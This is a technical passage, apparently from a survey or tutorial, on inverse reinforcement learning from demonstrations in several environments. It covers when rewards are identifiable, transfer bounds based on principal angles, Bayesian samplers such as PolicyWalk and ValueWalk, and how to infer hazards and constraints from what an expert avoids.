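
### Variables the expert cannot influence

Some tasks fail the test however many environments the learner adds. Suppose a street vendor decides every morning what to sell, and the weather affects sales. The vendor also enjoys sunshine, which adds 5 to the reward for each sunny day. Because the vendor can't change the weather, this enjoyment adds the same expected amount to every plan and so affects no decision, whether the town is dry or rainy.

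Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the actions or the rest of the state. They prove that when the state contains such a variable, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. The result applies to many practical problems, including stock control with fluctuating demand, wildfire management and investment.

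The vendor's love of sunshine does not stop a learner from predicting what the vendor will sell in another town. It would matter if the vendor could choose where to live, because the weather would then depend on the vendor's actions.

### Transfer without identification

Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for this weaker goal. Suppose the learner has observed experts in environments 1 and 2 and wants to plan in environment 3. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to an optimal policy in environment 3 exactly when observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. For this to hold, the rank of the matrix for all three environments must be exactly |S| higher than that of the matrix for the first two. The third environment adds |S| unknown values, and the new equations must be just enough to determine them.

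This was tested on a windy gridworld with 400 states, each a combination of a position and a wind direction. At every step the wind blew the agent one square further in a randomly drawn direction, and the experts differed only in the wind probabilities they faced. As the theorem predicts, their demonstrations never identified the reward. Adding experts narrowed down the possible rewards, but only up to the fourth expert. Planning with the reward recovered from four experts gave the optimal policy under new winds.

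Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number is four because there are four wind directions. That is plausible, because any list of probabilities for four directions is a weighted combination of four independent lists, so a fifth expert's wind adds no new equation.

Their other example is a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, and the firm controls only its capital. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, and identification needs a rank of 799. Two environments with different volatility in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of only 552. The transfer test still succeeded for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6.

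Restricting the reward to known features made it identifiable again. In this model the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, with weights 1, 1 and −1. Adding the three unknown weights to the equations gave a rank of 803, equal to the number of unknowns, so the equations determined the whole reward, including the constant. No weighting of these three features gives the same number in every state, so the learner can't add a constant without leaving the permitted class of rewards. However, the learner must have the right features. If the firm's managers also enjoyed running a large company, the weights couldn't represent that preference separately.

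To guarantee transfer under every possible change in the dynamics, a learner must identify the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that exact transfer to a set of dynamics that allows small changes in all directions requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Transfer to new winds requires less because only the wind's probabilities change.

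### Environments that barely differ

If the "switch" button fails 1% of the time in the second environment instead of half the time, the rank is still 3, and it would be 3 even if the button failed once in a million presses. But the expert now behaves almost identically in the two environments, pressing "switch" in A 71.09% of the time in the first and 71.08% in the second. The learner has to detect this difference to rule out an expert who just likes the button.

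Cao and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that the answer's stability depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The rank only counts how many of these values are nonzero. The smallest is always zero because of the constant, so stability depends on the ratio of the largest to the second smallest. That ratio is about 51 when the button fails half the time and about 4,000 when it fails 1% of the time.

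Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built an example in which this fails badly. It has two states, and the expert gets a reward of 1 for being in the second. In the first environment the actions have no effect, and in the second one action has a slight effect, of size β, in one state. The rank test succeeds for any β above zero. Yet when β is small, both experts are also almost optimal for the opposite reward, −1 for being in the second state, because their actions have little or no effect on which state they reach. In a new environment where actions do matter, planning with this reversed reward loses about 4.81.

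They replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. For each environment, the reward changes that the expert's demonstrations cannot reveal form a subspace with |S| dimensions. A change stays hidden in both environments only if it lies in both subspaces. *Principal angles* measure how far apart the directions in two subspaces are, starting with the closest pair. The first angle is always zero because adding a constant to the reward is hidden in every environment. The second is above zero exactly when the rank test succeeds, and a larger angle means that it succeeds by a wider margin.

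The angles are easy to calculate for the two-button world. The table pairs the original environment with four possible second environments. The last column assumes that the learner already knows the first policy exactly. It gives the number of choices in A that the learner needs in the second environment before the gap between the true reward and the "likes the button" reward reaches two standard errors.

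| Second environment | Rank | "Switch" pressed in A | Second angle | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2 | 71.1% | 0° | No number is enough |
| "Switch" fails 1% of the time | 3 | 71.1% | 0.03° | About 24 million |
| "Switch" fails half the time | 3 | 69.4% | 2.7° | About 2,900 |
| The two buttons trade functions | 3 | 28.9% | 84° | About 5 |

Swapping the buttons works so well because it separates which button the expert presses from where the expert ends up. Making a button unreliable separates them less, because both buttons still mostly do what they did before.

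Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then planning with that reward in any dynamics whatsoever loses at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where θ₂ is the second angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and the form of the entropy bonus. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large. A second theorem covers a learner with one expert. It limits the loss in a new environment when even the *largest* angle between the two environments is small, so a reward learned in one place is fairly safe to use in a very similar one. A pair of environments that is good for learning is therefore a poor pair for transferring a reward learned in only one of them.

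They tested the first theorem in a windy gridworld, with one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. They varied the wind strength and gave the learner between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert. A stronger wind made the angle larger and brought the learned reward closer to the true one. The learned reward also transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless gridworld with the actions reassigned. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same angles for a learner that selects its environments.

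The bounds are far too loose to estimate how many demonstrations a real task needs. With the usual entropy bonus, their constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). It also grows as the expert becomes more deterministic, because its choices then reveal less about how much it prefers one action to another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case, and their gridworld results show the predicted trend but don't show that the bound is tight.

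### What the theorems take for granted

The rank theorems assume that the learner knows both policies exactly, including the probabilities of actions the expert almost never takes. The equations use the logarithms of these probabilities, so rare actions are a serious problem. On the small board with the lava, the Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 steps into the lava about once in 15,000 visits to the start. A learner that has never seen this happen would estimate its probability as zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The estimates are therefore worst for the actions that would show how bad a hazard is. The same problem arises with an entropy-regularised expert.

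The theorems also require the expert's choices in every state. Cao and colleagues justify this for one endless demonstration in which the expert can get from any state to any other. An entropy-regularised expert takes every action some of the time, so it eventually tries every action in every state. Real demonstrations are short, and they do not determine the reward in states the expert never visits. Comparing two environments provides equations for a state only if the learner has seen the expert choose there in both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a minimum visiting frequency for every state, and their bound weakens with the inverse square of that frequency. Starting some episodes in every state, where possible, would satisfy the assumption.

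The third assumption is that the learner knows the dynamics. A small error in an estimated transition table can raise the rank of the matrix and make two identical environments look different. Rolland and colleagues give a safe version of the test for estimated dynamics. If every estimated table is within ε of the true one, the true matrix passes whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε √(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. In the two-button world, this test tolerates an error of about 0.023 with a button that fails half the time, but only 0.0004 with one that fails 1% of the time. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the second case needs several thousand times as much data.

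Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how such errors carry over from a source environment, where the expert acts, to a target environment, where the learner plans. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans as if the estimate were exact. Any misfit left from estimation then acts like a false reward during planning. Their alternative solves the equations of both environments together, which cancels the misfit's direct effect on the target values, but not the effect of errors in the estimated source dynamics.

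They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. With 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the target environment, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because the better estimates rarely changed which treatment the policy selected.

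Hao and colleagues' bound on regret shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes sixteen times as many observations. The bound also assumes that the identification problem has been solved. Because the expert acts in only one source environment, the demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined. Hao and colleagues fix that number as economists do, by assuming a reward for one action, here giving no treatment.

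### Planning with the ambiguity that remains

A learner that can't get more demonstrations still has to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the one that minimizes the largest regret over all rewards that still fit the demonstrations. This worst-case regret measures how much the ambiguity in the reward matters for the task.

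Suppose, for example, that the learner watches the expert in the corridor with a reward of 1 at the left end and x at the right, then has to act in a shorter corridor where each end is one step away. If it has seen the expert start only from cell 3, it knows that x is below 1.11 but has no lower limit for x. Going left is then the only safe choice, and the regret is at most 0.11. If it has also seen the expert start from cell 4, it knows that x is between 0.9 and 1.11. It still doesn't know which end is better, but going right 53% of the time limits its expected regret to about 0.05 for any x in that range.

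Preparing for the worst case can make a learner too cautious when the remaining rewards include some absurd ones. In a companion paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) minimise the average regret instead. This is simple because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best on average is the best policy for the average reward. They derive a formula for that average.

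The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is unbounded, so a learner that averages over it has to restrict it first. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. Their own choice removes this bias, but the average still depends on which choice the learner makes. Demonstrations from a second environment reduce this dependence by ruling out some of the rewards.

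### When other players are part of the environment

In a market, an expert's environment includes competitors who also make decisions. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) ask what a researcher has to vary to learn a firm's payoffs when they depend on its rivals' actions. They find that two kinds of variation serve different purposes.

New transition rules, which change how today's actions affect tomorrow's market, help separate present payoffs from future ones, as in the single-expert case. But they can't reveal how a rival's presence affects a firm's payoff. If a rival enters a market half the time, a firm that earns 10 when the rival enters and −10 when it stays out has the same average payoff as a firm that earns 0 either way. We can distinguish these cases only if the rival's entry rate changes.

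Liu and Lin prove that identifying unrestricted payoffs requires at least two sets of transition rules and at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up, where M is the number of market states and B is the number of possible combinations of rival actions. With two states and one rival that is either in or out of the market, the minimum is two sets of rules and three rival policies. When there are many rivals, assuming that each affects the payoff separately reduces the number of policies needed.

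Their results also show that estimating the reward may take a lot of data even when the rank test is passed. Rival policies of entering 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time can pass it. If the observed policies differ by about η, and the payoff depends on what d rivals do jointly, the data required grows at least as fast as 1/η^(2d). If the differences are ten times smaller, estimating the effect of one rival then requires at least a hundred times as much data, and estimating the joint effect of two requires at least ten thousand times as much. Adding more transition rules does not change this rate.

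American airline routes have very little of the necessary variation. Liu and Lin studied 241 routes where both American and Southwest appear, and Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 quarterly observations. The matrix had a rank of 42 out of 48, so the data identified some of the payoffs that depend on Southwest but not others. Even the most precisely measured of the identified payoffs had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. They estimated that narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

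## Bayesian inference from demonstrations in several environments

The rank theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's policy in each environment. In practice, the learner usually has only a few demonstrations from each. These rule out few reward functions with certainty, but they make some much more probable than others. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates it as demonstrations arrive.

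Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method for a single environment. The learner starts with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations. It then needs a likelihood, the probability that an expert with reward R would have acted as the expert did. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, so the likelihood of one step is π_R(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

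P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(a | s),

where the product runs over all the recorded steps in the demonstrations D. Multiplying the steps together is correct only if the expert follows a fixed policy, so the expert can't still be exploring or learning the task.

### One factor per environment

Extending this to M environments takes one factor for each:

P(R | D₁, …, D_M) ∝ P(R) × P(D₁ | R, E₁) × … × P(D_M | R, E_M).

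D_m stands for the demonstrations from environment E_m. The prior appears only once because all the environments share one reward. To compute each factor, the learner plans with the candidate reward under that environment's dynamics and discount factor, then computes how probable the expert's actions there are, given the resulting action values. A reward has to explain the demonstrations reasonably well in every environment to keep a high probability, since one tiny factor makes the whole product tiny.

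As Kleine Buening and colleagues note, the product of the likelihoods is valid if the demonstrations are independent given the reward and the dynamics. Given these and β, the expert's behaviour in one maze must provide no further information about its behaviour in another. Habit breaks this assumption. If an expert works out a route on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday without thinking, the formula counts the same decision twice.

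The formula still holds if the learner uses earlier demonstrations to choose the next environment, because the choice depends only on data the learner already has. If the *expert* chooses the environment, that choice is also evidence about the reward function, and the product of likelihoods omits it. For example, an expert who hates lava might avoid boards that contain it.

The formula also assumes that all the demonstrations come from the same reward function. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, consider this hard to guarantee in practice. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, which sorts the data into groups, each with its own reward function, without fixing the number of groups in advance.

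### Learning about lava from a detour

Suppose the learner knows that a goal is worth 1 but not whether lava is harmful. It assigns probability 1/2 each to lava rewards of −1 and 0. The expert has β = 5 and γ = 0.9, and a reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1), as in the corridor. To keep the arithmetic simple, the expert chooses once, at the start, between a short route that reaches the goal at step 2 and a long one that reaches it at step 4.

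If the lava is on the first square of the short route, that route is worth 0.9 when lava is harmless and −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 when it is harmful. The detour is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 either way. The Boltzmann formula gives the detour a probability of 0.298 if lava is harmless and 0.984 if it is harmful. The table also covers a second board, with the lava on the first square of the long route. The last column is the probability under harmful lava divided by the probability under harmless lava, which is the factor by which the choice multiplies the odds that lava is harmful.

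| Lava is on | Expert takes | Probability if harmful | Probability if harmless | Odds of harm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | Long route | 98.4% | 29.8% | 3.30 |
| Short route | Short route | 1.6% | 70.2% | 0.022 |
| Long route | Short route | 99.7% | 70.2% | 1.42 |
| Long route | Long route | 0.3% | 29.8% | 0.010 |

One detour raises the probability that lava is harmful from 0.5 to 0.77, and three raise it to 0.97. If the expert made the decision once and then repeated it out of habit, the probability after three detours should still be 0.77. A single walk through the lava would divide the odds that it is harmful by 45, which more than cancels the evidence from three detours.

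When the lava is on the long route, the expert's choice of the short route is much weaker evidence, because the expert would probably choose it even if lava were harmless. Ten such demonstrations multiply the odds by about 34, roughly as much as three detours, which multiply them by about 36. Making the lava worse wouldn't help much. The short route already has a probability of 0.70 when lava is harmless, and a probability can't exceed 1, so each demonstration can multiply the odds by at most 1.43.

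If the expert were perfectly optimal, those ten demonstrations would provide no evidence about whether the lava is harmful, since the expert would take the short route either way. But a single detour on the other board would prove that it is.

Each likelihood factor must be computed with the dynamics of the environment where the demonstration took place. A learner that scored the second board's demonstrations with the first board's map would wrongly infer that the expert had walked through lava. It would multiply the odds by 0.022 instead of 1.42 and become more confident of the wrong answer with every demonstration.

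The learner can plan with the posterior mean, the average of the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss in value, by the same argument that Lazzati and Metelli use for their average reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the learner can use the same average in every new environment. A learner that assigns probability p to harm plans as if the lava reward were −p. Suppose that on a new board the way around the lava takes 12 steps and is worth 0.31, while the short route is still worth 0.9 − p. The learner then crosses the lava if p is below 0.59. It would cross before seeing any demonstrations, but would go around after seeing the expert take one detour on the old board.

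### The denominator in the likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir give a slightly different formula for the posterior, making it proportional to P(R) × exp(β Σ Q⋆(s, a)), where the sum is over the recorded steps, and treating everything else as a constant. But the Boltzmann policy divides each exponential by a sum over all available actions, which depends on R and so is not constant. Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, give the same short formula for several environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the denominator.

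In the lava example, all the evidence comes from the denominator. The detour is worth 0.729 under both hypotheses, so the short formula gives them the same likelihood, and the learner's probability for each stays at 0.5 however many detours it sees. When an expert avoids something, the evidence about its reward lies in the value of the option it rejected, which appears only in the denominator. The short formula also favours reward functions that are high everywhere, because they raise the value of whatever the expert did.

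### How PolicyWalk samples rewards

For realistic problems nobody can calculate the posterior mean directly, because there are too many possible rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior instead, using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This is a random walk through the possible rewards that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves between points on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

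1. Start from a random reward vector and find its optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until there are none.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward vector on the grid.
3. Compute all the action values under the proposed reward, still assuming the old policy.
4. If some action now beats the one the policy recommends, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
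5. Divide the posterior probability of the proposed reward by that of the current one. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed reward. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
6. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The average of the recorded rewards approximates the posterior mean. Step 3 takes fairly little computation because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. Step 4 is usually quick too, since a small change in the reward seldom changes much of the policy. The total probability of the data, which is hard to compute, cancels in step 5.

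Ramachandran and Amir compared the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's algorithm in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One expert had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither was Boltzmann-rational. The Bayesian method still had lower reward error and a lower loss in value.

They also prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N, which they consider harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But smaller rewards also make a Boltzmann-rational expert less decisive, so the condition limits how strong the evidence can be. The bound also contains a factor that is exponential in β/(1 − γ). For β = 5, γ = 0.9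 and a largest reward of exactly 1/N, that factor is e²⁰⁰, so the theorem can't be used to estimate actual running times.

Each proposal takes more computation when there are several environments. Changing the reward of one square may leave the best policy unchanged in one maze and reverse it in another, so the sampler has to repeat steps 3 and 4 for every environment. Yusuke Nakata (中田, 2021) states in the thesis *複数のマルコフ決定過程における逆強化学習に関する研究* that computation grows at most linearly with the number of environments. With a hundred mazes, each proposal could take up to a hundred times as much computation as with one.

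### Using only some environments at each step

Nakata and Arai reduce this cost by checking each proposal against a random selection of environments, a mini-batch. For environment m, let Δ_m be the log-likelihood of its demonstrations under the proposed reward minus their log-likelihood under the current one. The ordinary sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposed reward R̃ if

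log u < log(P(R̃) / P(R)) + Δ₁ + … + Δ_M.

The mini-batch version draws N of the M environments, sums their Δs and multiplies the total by M/N to estimate the full sum. With eight environments and a mini-batch of one, the sampler plans in one environment per step instead of eight.

Nakata and Arai tested this on a windy grid with a reward of 1 in the upper right corner and 0 elsewhere. Each square had its own wind, which blew up, down, left, right or not at all, and at every step there was a 30% chance that the wind determined where the agent moved. Redrawing the winds produced a new environment. To score a learned reward, they planned with it in 100 environments with random winds and measured the regret under the true reward. They call this regret the expected value difference. They ran each experiment ten times.

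With demonstrations from eight environments, mini-batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 led to about the same regret. The computing time was comparable to that of Bayesian inference in a single environment.

They then fixed the mini-batch size at one and varied the number of environments that supplied demonstrations. The printed text says that the regret "decreases as the number of environments for reward estimation decreases", but the second "decreases" is almost certainly a misprint for "increases". As printed, the sentence would mean that fewer environments are better, which contradicts the paper's own advice to collect demonstrations in several environments. Nakata's thesis also describes this result, and there the estimated reward improves as the number of environments grows.

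More environments can also mean more demonstrations, which would improve the estimate even if the variety had no effect. To address this, the thesis separately compares the full sampler with ordinary single-environment inference, plotting the results against the *total* number of demonstrations. It reports that the multi-environment method reproduces the expert's policy better.

The windy grid is a favourable test for mini-batches because all the winds come from the same distribution, so no environment is likely to be much more informative than the rest. The lava example shows what can happen when one is. Suppose the learner has seen three detours on the board with lava on the short route, and one choice of the short route on the other board. The correct probability that lava is harmful is then 0.98. If the current sample is "harmful", a sampler that uses all the demonstrations moves to "harmless"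 on about 2% of proposals.

With a mini-batch of one, the sampler uses only one of the boards at each step and counts its evidence twice. It almost never moves to "harmless" when it draws the board with the detours, but it moves half the time when it draws the other board, because the evidence there is so weak. On average it accepts 25% of proposed moves to "harmless", and it always accepts a move back to "harmful", so it ends up giving "harmful" a probability of 0.80. A few decisive demonstrations among many uninformative ones can therefore lose much of their weight.

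This distortion affects regret only if it changes the plan. A learner that goes round the lava at 0.98 will often also do so at 0.80. The distortion matters more if the learner uses its uncertainty for something else, such as deciding whether it is safe to proceed or which demonstration to ask for next.

### What the prior decides

In the lava example, the learner started from even odds. If it had given harm a prior probability of only 10%, one detour would have raised that probability to 27% and three to 80%. The evidence has the same strength in both cases, so a more sceptical learner needs more detours to reach the same confidence.

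The prior usually covers every state, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest different shapes for different problems. A uniform prior between two limits represents ignorance. A normal or Laplace prior, which peaks at zero, suits tasks where most states don't matter. For planning problems with a few goals, they propose a Beta prior, which puts most of the probability near the two extremes. They also built a prior for adventure games in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it makes no difference whether a door is locked.

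Older methods often have an implicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. They recommend using the posterior mean instead of the most probable reward, because the posterior typically has several peaks.

A single reward estimate can hide other explanations of the same behaviour. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used a 3-by-3 grid where the episode ends in the top right corner, which gives a reward of 10. After 50 recorded steps, the posterior for the corner's reward still included mildly negative values. The expert might be heading there because it likes the corner, or because every other square is unpleasant and the corner is the way out. In the samples, the corner's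 reward was negative only when other squares' rewards were negative too. A second grid with a closer exit would help separate the two explanations, because an expert who only wanted to leave would use it.

The prior keeps its full influence over anything that behaviour can't reveal, however many environments the learner observes. If episodes never end, for example, the prior alone determines the overall level of the rewards. A normal prior centred on zero pulls the average reward towards zero. A posterior mean of −0.3 for plain floor may result entirely from that pull, so it doesn't show whether the expert dislikes walking on floor. The prior also strongly affects the estimate of how harmful the lava is, since an expert who avoids lava almost every time when its reward is −1 can hardly avoid it more often when its reward is −10.

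Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all the states are non-negative and add up to 1. This fixes the scale of the rewards, but a hazard can then only have a lower reward than ordinary floor, not a negative one.

### Estimating how reliable the expert is

The strength of the evidence also depends on β. The next table repeats the two main cases of the lava example for a careless, a fairly careful and a very careful expert.

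| β | Detour, with lava on the short route | Short route, with lava on the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odds × 1.52 | Odds × 1.41 |
| 5 | Odds × 3.30 | Odds × 1.42 |
| 20 | Odds × 31.6 | Odds × 1.03 |

A very careful expert would hardly take a detour without a reason, though a careless one may take it by accident. When a very careful expert takes the short route on the other board, the learner learns almost nothing about that expert's view of lava, because such an expert nearly always takes the shorter of two harmless routes.

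Ramachandran and Amir treat β as known. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that an MCMC sampler can infer it along with the reward, by giving β a prior and proposing changes to both. Varied environments help because the learner can use those without the unknown hazard to measure the expert's reliability. On a board with the same two routes and no lava, the expert takes the short one 54% of the time at β = 1, 70% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 20. If the expert takes the short route ten times in a row, the learner has odds of 25 to 1 for β = 20 over β = 5. A single detour on a lava board is then much stronger evidence than before.

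This works because the learner knows the reward for reaching the goal. Otherwise, it couldn't distinguish β from the scale of the rewards. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say that an advantage of their Dirichlet prior is that it separates the two.

The expert may also be more reliable in some environments than in others. A driver who is precise on a dry road might be erratic on ice, and a learner that assumes the same β for both would treat the mistakes on ice as stronger evidence about the reward than they are. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's first model draws its reliability parameters from a Gamma distribution that the learner also infers, and the same approach would work with a single reward and a separate β for each environment. The drawback is that a few demonstrations from a new environment have to provide information about both its β and the reward.

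One alternative avoids the Boltzmann formula, which its proponents find awkward and hard to justify. The learner first infers the expert's policy from the demonstrations. It then places a prior on how far that policy falls short of optimal, and assigns more probability to rewards under which the shortfall is a likely size. A designer may find it easier to say that an expert probably loses less than 5% of the achievable value than to choose the Boltzmann parameter β.

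An expert can also make mistakes because it misjudges the environment. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) jointly infers the expert's reward and its beliefs about the dynamics, with a prior on how accurate those beliefs are.

### Faster samplers and approximations

PolicyWalk is slow even in one environment, because it has to keep solving planning problems. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and works out which reward would produce them:

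R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This takes one pass through the states and no planning. The calculation is also smooth once a soft maximum replaces the maximum, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make large moves that the sampler will probably accept.

Successive samples from a random walk resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per *effective* sample, one that gives as much information as an independent draw. They also ran a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

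| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At these rates, PolicyWalk takes 68 hours to produce a thousand effective samples for the largest grid, and ValueWalk takes 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods' results on the smallest grid and found matching posteriors.

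These savings don't carry over directly to several environments. Action values for one maze directly give a reward, but the learner must still compute the action values that this reward produces in the next maze, which is the planning problem ValueWalk was meant to avoid. With eight mazes, the method would avoid only one planning problem out of eight. Proposing action values separately for each maze doesn't work either, because they would almost always imply different rewards. A multi-environment version would have to propose only values that imply the same reward, which is the condition that Cao and colleagues' identification theorem imposes on two value functions. Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk on one environment at a time.

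Variational methods are faster still. They approximate the posterior with a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution for each reward, and adjust its parameters to fit the posterior as closely as possible. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, a variational method called AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes and ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. Both came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so.

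AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were much worse. In the 3-by-3 grid, which had a hazard with a reward of −30 next to the start, AVRIL's posteriors for some squares were far too narrow, because it learns a single estimate of the action values and ignores the uncertainty in them. The posteriors gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard. AVRIL also rated the hazard no lower than most other squares. The expert had never stepped on the hazard, and because AVRIL doesn't use the dynamics, it couldn't infer that the expert was avoiding it. A version with access to the dynamics corrected this last error. ValueWalk has the same limitation when it runs without the dynamics.

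Overconfidence of this kind is especially harmful when the evidence comes from several environments. If the learner wrongly rules out a hazard in one maze and uses that posterior as its prior for the next, it will update too little on demonstrations that could reveal the hazard.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use their Bayesian algorithm only on small tabular tasks because it requires so much computation. For simulated robots, they replace the posterior with a few rewards, each learned by a neural method from the demonstrations in one environment, and give them equal probability.

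## Inferring hazards from what the expert avoids

A learner can identify a goal by seeing the expert go to it, but can identify a hazard only if the expert gives something up to avoid it. On the small board with the lava, the optimal expert's detour leaves five squares unvisited: two of lava, two of plain floor and the small goal. An unvisited square may therefore be dangerous, worthless or out of the way, and may even be worth something. The evidence against the lava is that the expert takes a route two moves longer than the straight one through it. A new layout changes the number of extra moves needed to avoid the lava, which lets a learner measure how bad the hazard is.

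### Bracketing a penalty

Suppose a goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9, the expert is optimal and a hazard has an unknown reward p. As in the corridor, a reward at step t is multiplied by γ^(t−1). The direct route crosses the hazard at step 1 and reaches the goal at step 2, so it is worth p + 0.9. The only other route avoids the hazard, and its length varies between layouts.

| The detour reaches the goal at | Value of the detour | Avoiding the hazard shows | Crossing it shows |
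|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0.81 | p < −0.09 | p > −0.09 |
| Step 8 | 0.48 | p < −0.42 | p > −0.42 |
| Step 12 | 0.31 | p < −0.59 | p > −0.59 |
| Never (there is no detour) | 0 | p < −0.90 | p > −0.90 |

The expert's choice to take the detour that arrives at step 8 shows that p is below −0.42, but it could be −0.43 or −1,000. If the expert crosses the hazard when the only detour arrives at step 12, p must be above −0.59, but the hazard could be harmless. Together, the two demonstrations place p between −0.59 and −0.42. A learner that doesn't know the goal's value can infer only that the penalty is between 42% and 59% of it. If the expert makes mistakes, each choice shifts the probabilities of different values of p instead of setting a hard limit, as in the Bayesian calculation for a single detour.

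Lengthening the detour can show at most that p is below −0.90, as in the last row of the table, where the expert would rather stay put than cross. To detect a larger penalty, the learner needs a larger goal reward or a lower chance of entering the hazard. Suppose the direct route runs beside the hazard, and the expert slips into the hazard only 1% of the time. That route is worth 0.01p + 0.9, so if the expert still prefers the detour that arrives at step 8, p must be below −42. Varying the noise across environments can therefore reveal larger penalties than varying only the walls.

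### Penalties and bans

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a ban. Researchers usually write a ban as a constraint, so the agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on how often it enters certain states, which is zero in the strictest case.

Refusals alone can't show whether an expert assigns a hazard a large penalty or treats it as banned, because a large enough penalty explains any finite number of refusals. The two differ in how the expert responds when the goal's value or the risk changes. An expert with a penalty crosses the hazard once the goal is valuable enough, or accepts the slippery path once slipping is rare enough, whereas an expert with an absolute ban does neither. If the rule instead allows up to a 1% chance of entering the hazard, the expert accepts a 1% chance for a goal worth 1 but refuses a 2% chance for a goal worth 1,000.

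The difference between a ban and a penalty matters for transfer. Suppose the expert has a ban, but the learner explains its detours with a penalty of −1. If the goal is worth 1 and the detour arrives at step 8, the learner correctly takes the detour, which is worth 0.48, because crossing is worth −0.1. If the goal is worth 10, crossing is worth 8 under the learned reward and the detour only 4.78, so the learner walks through the hazard while the expert would still go round. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues for hard constraints over "softened" penalties in safety-critical settings. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the learner treats safety explicitly.

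### Finding the most likely ban

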